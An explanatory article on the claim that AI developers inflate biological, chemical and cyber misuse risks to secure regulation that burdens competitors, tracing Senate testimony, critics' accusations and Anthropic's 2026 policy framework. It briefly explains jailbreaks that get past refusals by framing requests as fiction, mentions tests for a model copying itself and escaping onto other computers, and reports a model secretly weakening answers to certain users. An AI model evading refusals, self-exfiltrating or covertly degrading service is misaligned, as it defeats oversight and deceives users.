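# The claim that AI developers warn of weapons misuse to shut out competitors

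## The weapons warnings of 2023 and the rules proposed with them

Since 2023 a number of AI researchers and investors, including the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, have accused the leading AI companies of playing up the danger that someone will use an AI model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a large cyberattack. These critics say the companies do this to obtain regulation that they can afford but that smaller firms, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download, cannot meet. The companies maintain that the danger is real. The dispute goes back to two US Senate hearings in May and July 2023, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to regulate their own industry.

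### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Few exist, because training takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Witnesses at the July hearing spoke of costs of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for a single large model. Training produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types.

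With a closed model, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send requests to it, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model and block users. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, which is why researchers and small companies value such models. The developer cannot see what these users do or recall the copies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, pointed out at the July hearing that retuning a published model for a new purpose costs very little compared with the hundred million dollars or so spent training it (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A user can therefore remove much of the caution that the developer trained into the model. Most witnesses in 2023 said "open source" when they meant open-weight.

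Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. The term excludes accidents and the worry that an AI system might escape its developers' control, although the senators and witnesses often conflated these. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools already available. A model provides almost no uplift if it only repeats information found in any library, even if its answer looks alarming, but a great deal if it gets a novice past a step that normally takes years in a laboratory.

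Weapons risk also became a stated reason for the way developers train their models. A developer cannot easily find and delete the dangerous parts of what a model has learned, so it trains the model to refuse certain requests. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the Senate that Anthropic had done this for biology after studying the risk, and had built systems to detect and disrupt users who broke its rules. Users can sometimes get past such refusals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, explained why at the May hearing, whose official record is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said that nobody knows how to build a system that understands harm in general, so developers collect labelled examples and the system classifies new requests by their similarity to those. A prompt that gets past the refusal, for instance by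 presenting the request as fiction, is called a jailbreak, and once one person has found it others can copy it. Developers justify their work on resisting jailbreaks by treating them as security vulnerabilities, since a refusal may be what prevents an attacker from getting real uplift. That justification depends on the claim that the model can provide uplift. Weapons risk was not the only reason for refusals, or at first the most prominent. Asked in May for examples of harmful requests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content.

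### Altman's licence

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, beside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he suggested in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires permission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away.

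Altman gave the fullest version of his proposals when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. He first called for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards, according to the U.S. Senate record. He also proposed tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

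Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for later systems, not the models then on sale, as the field moved towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall, Altman said the easiest method was a threshold of computing power used in training, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to require a licence for any model with capabilities on a set list, which would be harder to draw up but in his view more accurate. Ossoff asked for examples. Altman would rather have sent them later, but he named a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents. That was the only time in the questioning that he brought up biological weapons. He argued for a licence because the technology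 in general was becoming more powerful.

Altman told Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a small scale, and that less capable models could have a different framework. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry until China or somebody else pulled ahead, and might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not offer everyone else a full exemption, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

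The licence requirement therefore depended on capability, and a start-up or open-weight project that crossed the threshold would also have needed a licence. Altman did not say whether an agency could ever license a model whose weights anyone can download, and his written answers of 22 June did not settle this. In those answers, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing only for future generations of the most capable models, and compared the licence with those in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensees might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. If that security includes preventing outsiders from obtaining the weights, an open-weight release cannot meet the condition. Altman listed two questions as unresolved: how to define the covered models, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily.

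The suspicion that such a rule would favour OpenAI came up at the same hearing. Marcus, who wanted an agency himself, raised the risk of regulatory capture in his answer to Welch. He meant that an industry could bend regulation towards its own interests, producing rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. Senator Cory Booker asked whether there was danger in so few companies making the most advanced models. Altman replied that there were dangers but also benefits, because the public would have fewer companies to watch carefully. This can easily sound like a preference for keeping the number of companies small, but it is also a fair description of how oversight works, and Altman went on to say that consumers need a choice of providers. Unlike Altman, the third witness,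 Montgomery, whose company was much older and larger than OpenAI, opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, together with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his written testimony, Amodei divided the risks of AI into problems already present, such as bias and misinformation; misuse for large-scale destruction, two to three years away (mid-2025 to mid-2026); and, further off, the loss of control over autonomous systems. He wanted the senators to focus on the second group, and within it on biology. Near the end of the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the target years for putting restraints in place, with "some chance of 2024".

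Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. He wrote that certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and that takes specialised expertise. The study tested whether AI models could supply it, and they could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". The rest of his argument extrapolated from trends in AI development. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates amount to growth of about sixfold to twentyfold a year, which is about 30-fold over two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the high rate. If these trends continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all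 the missing steps unless developers put safeguards in place, and that many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Amodei described the findings only in broad terms, offered senators a private briefing, and reported that the officials and research institutes he had already briefed found the results "disquieting". He had good reason to withhold detail, since a precise account of which steps a model can supply would help an attacker. But the public had no test scores or comparison with people working without AI, and so no measure of uplift. The growth figures describe the resources that go into training. They don't show how much more practical biology a model learns from thirty times as much, which Amodei estimated by extending the trend. He did give dates, which makes his forecast easier to check than most.

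He urged Congress to secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers; to require testing and auditing of new models; and to fund research into testing, which he called a science in its infancy. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, as overseer, though he told the senators he did not mind whether they created a new body or used an existing one. Models would have to pass tests both during development and before release, with national-security risks tested first. Unlike Altman, he made no explicit provision for small firms in his written testimony, and at one point he wrote of mandating the tests "for all models". He also warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, including at Anthropic, and that this might be necessary.

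Amodei stopped short of calling for a ban on open models. He wrote that bad actors could get round the precautions of responsible companies by building their own AI, stealing it, or repurposing open-source models if powerful enough ones appeared. At the hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, asked about open release and brought up Meta's Llama model. Amodei replied, in Hendrix's transcript, that open source speeds up most sciences, that small and medium-sized models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks. He objected to continuing the practice as models grew, which he called "a very dangerous path". He explained that a company that controls its model can revoke a user's access or change what the model will do, but that after an uncontrolled release "there's no ability to do that". He allowed that there might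 be ways to release weights so that the guardrails are harder to strip out, and wanted the advocates of open release to solve that problem. He also thought "open source" was a misnomer when a large company gives away a model that cost it tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that such a company should have different obligations.

Anthropic had a commercial interest. It sold access to a closed model, so a limit on large open releases would have restricted Meta but not Anthropic's own product. When Hawley asked whether Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, Amodei accepted that this was broadly correct. But Bengio, the professor testifying beside him, went further than Amodei. He told the senators that an immediate fix for some kinds of misuse was to avoid releasing more large pre-trained models, and that government could ensure this.

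### Licences, tests, disclosure and liability

Altman asked for licensing and Amodei for compulsory testing. Since then, critics have often had licensing in mind while defenders meant testing or public reporting. The two sides can then end up arguing about different rules, which cost different firms different amounts. In Congress, Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a single framework that combined an oversight body, licensing, registration, audits and public disclosure.

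Under a licensing regime, a developer may not train or release a covered model until a government body agrees, and that body can withdraw its agreement. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) pointed out that licensing requires a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies and standards for judging a model before it reaches the market. It warned that licensing could weigh most heavily on developers with few resources, hinder useful safety research and leave market power with a handful of rich companies. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) expanded this analysis, assessing disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate regimes. Altman had changed course by May 2025, when he told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in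 the Senate* (2025).

A mandatory test requires the developer to examine a model for specified dangers, or to let outsiders do it. If the developer need only report a bad result, the rule is close to a disclosure duty. If the model must pass before release, as Amodei proposed, and a government body decides what counts as passing, the test works much like a licence for that one model. Amodei described the arrangement at the hearing as "basically prior restraint". Unlike a test, a licence can also apply to the developer. Bengio, for example, asked for licences for people and organisations.

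A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the government or the public, for example, that a model exists (registration), what the developer's own tests found, or that something has gone wrong, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. This was the least contentious idea of the summer. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines must, the July witnesses all agreed, and Amodei saw no real trade-off with innovation. Stanford HAI likewise favoured reports of harmful incidents, along with outside audits under government oversight, because officials would learn about the risks without first having to build a large new agency.

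A liability rule lets people who suffer harm sue afterwards, without setting conditions in advance. Hawley proposed this to Altman in May as an alternative to an agency, which he expected the industry to capture. Marcus thought it too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. A remedy that arrives after the harm is also poorly suited to a mass-casualty attack. The threat of a lawsuit may still change what a company releases. With open-weight models, it is hard to decide who should be liable for a copy that a stranger has altered. Altman wanted the law to consider whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had worked to overcome them. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model with selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and argued that a warning on the packet would not free the seller from blame if someone built a bomb.

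## The accusation: what Ng, LeCun and investors claim

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that some of those calling for AI regulation stood to profit from it. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, the investor Bill Gurley and David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, have since made similar charges. Some accuse the companies of bad faith, while others argue only that regulation favours companies that are already large. Much of what they said in 2023 was about human extinction, with little about weapons.

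### The first accusations, in 2023

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of AI. Andreessen explained the comparison on a podcast that his firm sponsors (Fortune, 2023). Devout Christians supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America's morals, while criminals supported it because they expected to get rich by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that want regulation to shield them from competitors. Andreessen wanted large AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, but "not allowed to achieve regulatory capture" or form a government-protected cartel (extracts reproduced by buchman.co.il). This can work without anyone lying, because the bootleggers can leave the warnings to the Baptists. But a chief executive who fears AI and also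 stands to gain from a licence belongs to both groups.

Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, spoke about regulatory capture at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that September. According to Fortune (2023), he got the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (Blank, 2023) recounts that he told stories from telecoms, electronic health records and Covid antigen tests, then warned against premature regulation of AI and explained why the incumbents favored it. According to an automated summary of the recording on TubeGraph, Gurley also accused the incumbents of disparaging open source because they see it as their biggest threat, and objected to Altman's proposed agency. Evidence from other industries can show how regulation tends to affect competition, but not whether AI companies believe their own warnings or whether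 the warnings are true.

Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford, was blunter about motive. He told the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October 2023 that some large technology companies did not want open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider reported that he called this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling licensing, which he saw as a result of this fear, a "massively, colossally dumb idea". In Business Insider's summary, Ng accuses big tech of "lying", but the word does not appear in the remarks it quotes. Those remarks still come close to that accusation, because creating fear to keep out a competitor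 is bad faith.

The interview was about extinction, a risk that AI leaders had raised publicly. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics. Ng considered weapons as one possible route to extinction. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter published in his newsletter, The Batch, a few days before the interview appeared, he described asking worried people how AI could kill everyone. They mentioned a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon and an AI system wiping people out inadvertently. Ng found the answers vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He did not doubt that many of these people were sincere, but he was suspicious of those with money or attention to gain, and of lobbyists who were telling policymakers that AI was so dangerous that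 large models needed licences.

Late that year, Ng separated the dangers more carefully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, discussing extinction, cyberattacks and bioweapons one at a time. He again accused large companies of having an interest in "hyping up fear to create regulations". He also sketched a calculation of the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue below 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to catch it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone below 1 in 100, which together give a risk below 1 in 10 million. He offered this as an illustration of the method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable.

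He did no such calculation for weapons, relying instead on an analogy and on conversations with experts. He compared a chatbot's help in making a bioweapon to its advice on winning an Olympic medal (find a good coach, train hard), which leaves the medal about as hard to win as before. He argued that the laboratory work and spreading the agent would remain very difficult, and most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. On cyberattacks, he expected defenders to gain more than attackers because they could find and fix their own flaws, though he acknowledged that a hostile state might find holes that a regional bank had missed. He asked Congress to fund agencies that could properly work out the steps in an attack and their odds.

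On 29 October 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (DailyAI reproduced the posts). He was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had listed the three executives beside academics such as Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton as people whose arguments about existential risk deserved an answer. LeCun was gentler with the academics, telling Hinton two days later that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. But he also wrote that at least one big technology company was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He presumably meant Meta, his employer, and the remark clearly implies that others were lying.

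Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. Such a denial is easy to make and proves little. Hinton's reply is stronger evidence, but it refutes only the claim that everyone who warns is seeking market power, which neither Ng nor LeCun had made.

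### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

In November 2025, LeCun first made the accusation directly about a report of misuse. Anthropic had announced on the 13th that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its models to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with little human involvement. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", and that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack.

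LeCun had some support for the word "dubious". Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the usual technical traces, such as domain names and file signatures, which other organisations need to search their own networks for the same attackers, so outsiders could verify very little. The report could still be true, and The Stack cited the security firm Volexity, which had published such traces a month earlier for a suspected China-linked group that it was confident used language models. The missing traces also don't show why Anthropic published the report, which was LeCun's main point.

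LeCun's remarks in 2026 were less clear about motive. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it because of its hacking ability, he called the drama "BS from self-delusion", which suggests he thought the company believed its own warnings (quoted in Telecomlive, *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*). At the United Nations' Open Source Week that year, he discussed cyberattacks and recipes for bioweapons together and said people in industry and academia had "very widely overstated" the dangers (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century, but offered no evidence in the speech about what models can or can't do for an attacker.

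Ng kept up the accusation while conceding part of the risk. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he still wrote that big AI companies call AI dangerous to block the free distribution of open-source competitors. That June, after Mythos had led the White House to issue an executive order on frontier models, he published *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, which distinguished the new worry about software flaws from the "science-fiction narratives" of earlier lobbying. "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk," he wrote. He considered the order a reasonable compromise but feared that lobbyists would find a real danger more useful than an imaginary one.

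Another of Ng's letters that month, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), concerned Anthropic's terms of use. He wrote that the company's limits on using its new model, Claude Fable 5, for hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified. But he objected that Anthropic also stopped developers from using the model to build competing ones, and had at first secretly weakened its answers to people it detected doing such work. He saw this as using "safety" to hinder competitors. This complaint is more concrete than anything he said in 2023, because it concerns a restriction that users could run into. However, it is about a private company's product and involves no regulation.

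### Sacks and Anthropic

Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, Clark calls AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people must come to understand before they can tame it. The passage expresses fear of the technology itself and does not mention terrorists or hackers. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

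Sacks accused Anthropic in July 2026 of not wanting competition from open models, and in August he argued directly with Amodei. The argument started on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, where the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks again described Amodei's strategy as regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and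 Sacks expected AI models to queue for approval in the same way.

Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". This is hard to reconcile with the charge of fear-mongering, because someone who thinks AI is too powerful for a few companies to control already accepts much of the warning. The remaining disagreement is over who should have the technology.

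In September Amodei published an essay calling for government oversight of frontier development. Sacks answered that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). On 30 November Amodei published a second part, proposing compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the proposals obvious "regulatory capture", because large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and start-ups could not.

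Sacks's point about permission is a fair but inconclusive test of sincerity. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and Amodei wanted legislation because he thought nothing else would "ensure universal compliance". Anthropic had by then delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, a real but small sacrifice. VandeHei and Allen present the November appeals from Anthropic and OpenAI chiefly as warnings that AI could escape human control, so Sacks's latest accusation is only loosely connected with weapons.

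### Three versions of the accusation

These statements contain at least three accusations. The strong version is that developers knowingly exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that hurt their competitors. Ng's interview, LeCun's reply to Murphy and Sacks's post about fear-mongering all come close to this. The middle version is that developers believe their own warnings but choose the remedies that suit them, such as a licence where a duty to report test results might be enough.

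The weak version of the accusation is that rules with heavy compliance costs entrench the firms that can already pay them, whatever anyone believes or intends. Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made this argument in late 2023. He told TechNewsWorld, in *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, that large firms have the capital and expertise to comply, and that this "creates a moat around the established players". Gurley's slogan that regulation is the friend of the incumbent also fits this version, because it would apply even to incumbents who never asked for regulation.

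The accusers seldom state the middle version outright, but Ng has described how someone could come to fit it. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in October 2024, describes people who begin with mild warnings, become more alarmist as they get attention or praise, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. Such people profit from exaggeration and also believe what they say. Ng also listed plainer incentives, such as burdening competitors with regulation or impressing investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He conceded that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and said he preferred to argue about policies on their merits, which is good advice that he had not followed in the interview a year earlier.

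AI developers also have an incentive to exaggerate danger to impress investors and customers, which complicates the strong version of the accusation. Altman has accused Anthropic of something similar. In a remark that Ng quoted in June 2026, he compared its marketing to announcing that one has built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. A company could exaggerate to attract investors and customers without wanting any regulation, so evidence of hype is not by itself evidence of attempted regulatory capture.

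### The argument in five steps

Applied to weapons and assembled from these statements, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers have used the risk of weapons misuse to ask for restrictive rules.
2. Such rules burden the developers' rivals more than the developers themselves, and open-weight rivals most of all.
3. The developers' lobbying fits the aim of burdening those rivals.
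4. The risk is weaker than the developers state.
5. So a commercial motive explains the warnings better than the evidence does.

The weak version needs only premise 2 and somebody, not necessarily a developer, to propose the rules. The middle version needs premises 1, 2 and 3. It doesn't need premise 4, because a company could describe the danger of bioweapons accurately and still favour the remedy that hurts its competitors. The strong version needs all five steps, and it also needs the developers to know that they are exaggerating, because even if premise 4 is true, they may simply be mistaken.

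Premise 1 would fail if the developers had asked only for light rules, or had justified strict ones on other grounds. Altman fits the premise poorly, since biological weapons barely figured in his 2023 case for a licence. Amodei fits it much better, because biology was central to his case for compulsory tests. Yet Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises him for proposing transparency rules first and binding ones later, when his own warnings warranted stronger regulation quite soon. A company exaggerating a danger to get strict rules should not need critics to urge it to ask for them. But Amodei was asking for binding rules by late 2026, so the answer depends on the period.

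A rule that exempts the companies it would supposedly shut out would count against premise 2. Exemptions of the kind Amodei described would protect most start-ups, if they are in the text of the law and not only in a company's account of its intentions. They would not protect a rival above the coverage threshold, so anyone testing the premise has to specify the rival and the rule. The threshold is the level of computing, revenue or spending at which a rule begins to apply. Some critics object to how a law could change later, whatever its text says now. The blogger Zvi complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw of a new bill conceded that it would not kill open source, but still called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds later. Thresholds do move, but that objection applies to every possible threshold, so it doesn't help distinguish good bills from bad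 ones.

Frightening officials can also backfire. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for all users worldwide. Ng said that a company makes such controls more likely when it markets its product through fear. Anthropic may still have hoped for rules that would burden others, but fear looks like an unreliable way to get them.

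Evidence for or against premise 3 has to come from particular bills. The premise is weaker if developers opposed measures that would have burdened their rivals, or pressed for exemptions that helped those rivals. It is also weaker if they fought every binding rule, because a firm that resists all regulation isn't trying to use regulation to shut out competitors. That would hardly be to the firm's credit, since it may not be acting on its own warnings either. Altman's turn against prior approval in 2025 weakens the premise in this second way.

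Premise 4 is an empirical claim about uplift, and it has to specify a date and a type of weapon. For biology, the most direct evidence against it would be a controlled trial in which novices with an AI model got much further than novices with only the internet. Ng suggested another sign in 2023. He expected drug companies to be producing numerous cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to make a dangerous organism. But an attacker who copies a known pathogen needs no new discovery, and so could succeed before those cures appear. Ng has since accepted that cyberattacks are a legitimate risk, so an accuser who cites him for premise 4 now has to specify which danger they mean.

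Step 5 compares two explanations, and warnings from people without the motive are evidence against it. LeCun answers that such people help the companies inadvertently. That is possible, but if independent scientists are dismissed as deceived and executives as scheming, no warning could be evidence against the accusation. The accuser needs a separate reason to think the scientists are mistaken, and that reason can only be premise 4.

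The strong version of the accusation adds that developers know they are exaggerating. Internal messages in which executives dismissed the danger would support this, and private alarm would count against it. VandeHei and Allen cite a report from November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The report covers employees rather than executives and does not single out weapons. But employees who thought the danger was a sales pitch would have little reason to want their company to stop training models.

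## What the developers asked for and what governments adopted

Altman asked the Senate to require licences in May 2023, and Amodei asked for compulsory tests two months later. By 2025 both men wanted much less, and they did not call for binding controls again until 2026. Congress has not enacted any of their proposals. Premise 1 of the accusation is that developers used weapons risk to ask for restrictive rules. Whether these requests support it depends on how strict each proposal was and how much it relied on weapons risk.

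### From licences to disclosure, 2023 to 2025

Six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability would have been exempt from these rules and from licensing. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes the founders' warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". Above the threshold, the proposal was close to a licensing system, because the authority could have stopped a system from being deployed. But nobody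 had yet built such a system, so the rule would not have burdened any rival then on the market.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a long paper published that July by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, fits premise 1 better. The authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They worried that a model might let a non-expert design biological or chemical weapons, that nobody could reliably prevent misuse after release, and that dangerous capabilities would spread. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce compliance, and they considered licensing as one option for enforcement. However, a note in the paper stated that authorship did not imply endorsement by anyone's employer, so the paper is weak evidence of what the companies wanted.

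Both companies then moved away from prior permission. By May 2025, Altman was calling it disastrous. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it argued for a similar federal standard. Amodei explained this preference for disclosure rules in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written too early, in his view, might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

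This account says little about the compulsory tests that Amodei requested in 2023, though he returned to asking for binding rules in June 2026, roughly on the schedule he had given the senators. In between, Anthropic kept warning about biological risks while asking mainly for reports, which does not match premise 1. A sceptic can answer that companies ask for what they think they can get. Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote that such measures had "felt like all that was possible".

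### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

By the time of that essay, Amodei thought the danger was clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and he believed biological risks might soon follow. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is addressed mainly to the US federal government.

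The rules would apply only to a developer that meets two conditions. First, it must develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing the training used.) Second, it must earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both money thresholds would be exempt, however capable its model. The spending threshold would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little. Neither condition depends on whether a developer publishes its weights, so a large open-weight developer would have the same duties as Anthropic.

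Anthropic wanted a government agency to review these thresholds at least once a year. It noted that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. It did not say whether the revenue and spending test, which the exemption for start-ups depends on, would still apply after that change.

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The first two are misuse risks, and Amodei's essay used them to convey urgency. For Anthropic in mid-2026, premise 1 is straightforwardly true if the rules were restrictive.

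Most of the proposed requirements were disclosure duties. Developers would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. They would also publish a risk report every six months. When they released a model materially more capable than their own earlier ones, or weakened a model's safeguards, they would publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results. A company two years behind the leaders would therefore still have to publish a system card when its own models materially improved. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days.

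Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledged that few organisations can yet do this work. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, it suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested exploring a licence for evaluators, but did not propose one for developers.

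The security rules would require developers to protect their weights from theft, including by insiders. Anthropic also wanted official channels for covered developers to report distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission, to the agency and to one another. This clause serves Anthropic's commercial interest most plainly, because distillation lets a rival copy expensive work cheaply. It also has a safety purpose, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The clause would set up reporting channels without banning anything.

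Anthropic was much less definite about blocking a dangerous model. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter deployment, and listed several options. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, forbid the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested that the agency could be required to seek these remedies in court and barred from acting on its own view of the risk. Governments could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

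A developer would not need a licence or any other permission to release a model, and the agency would step in only after one of the listed failures. The comparison with the FAA suggests a stricter system, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified the design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the plan as a federal agency with the power to block a release "from Day 1". That description fits the FAA analogy better than it fits the framework, which presents this power as one option that governments might phase in.

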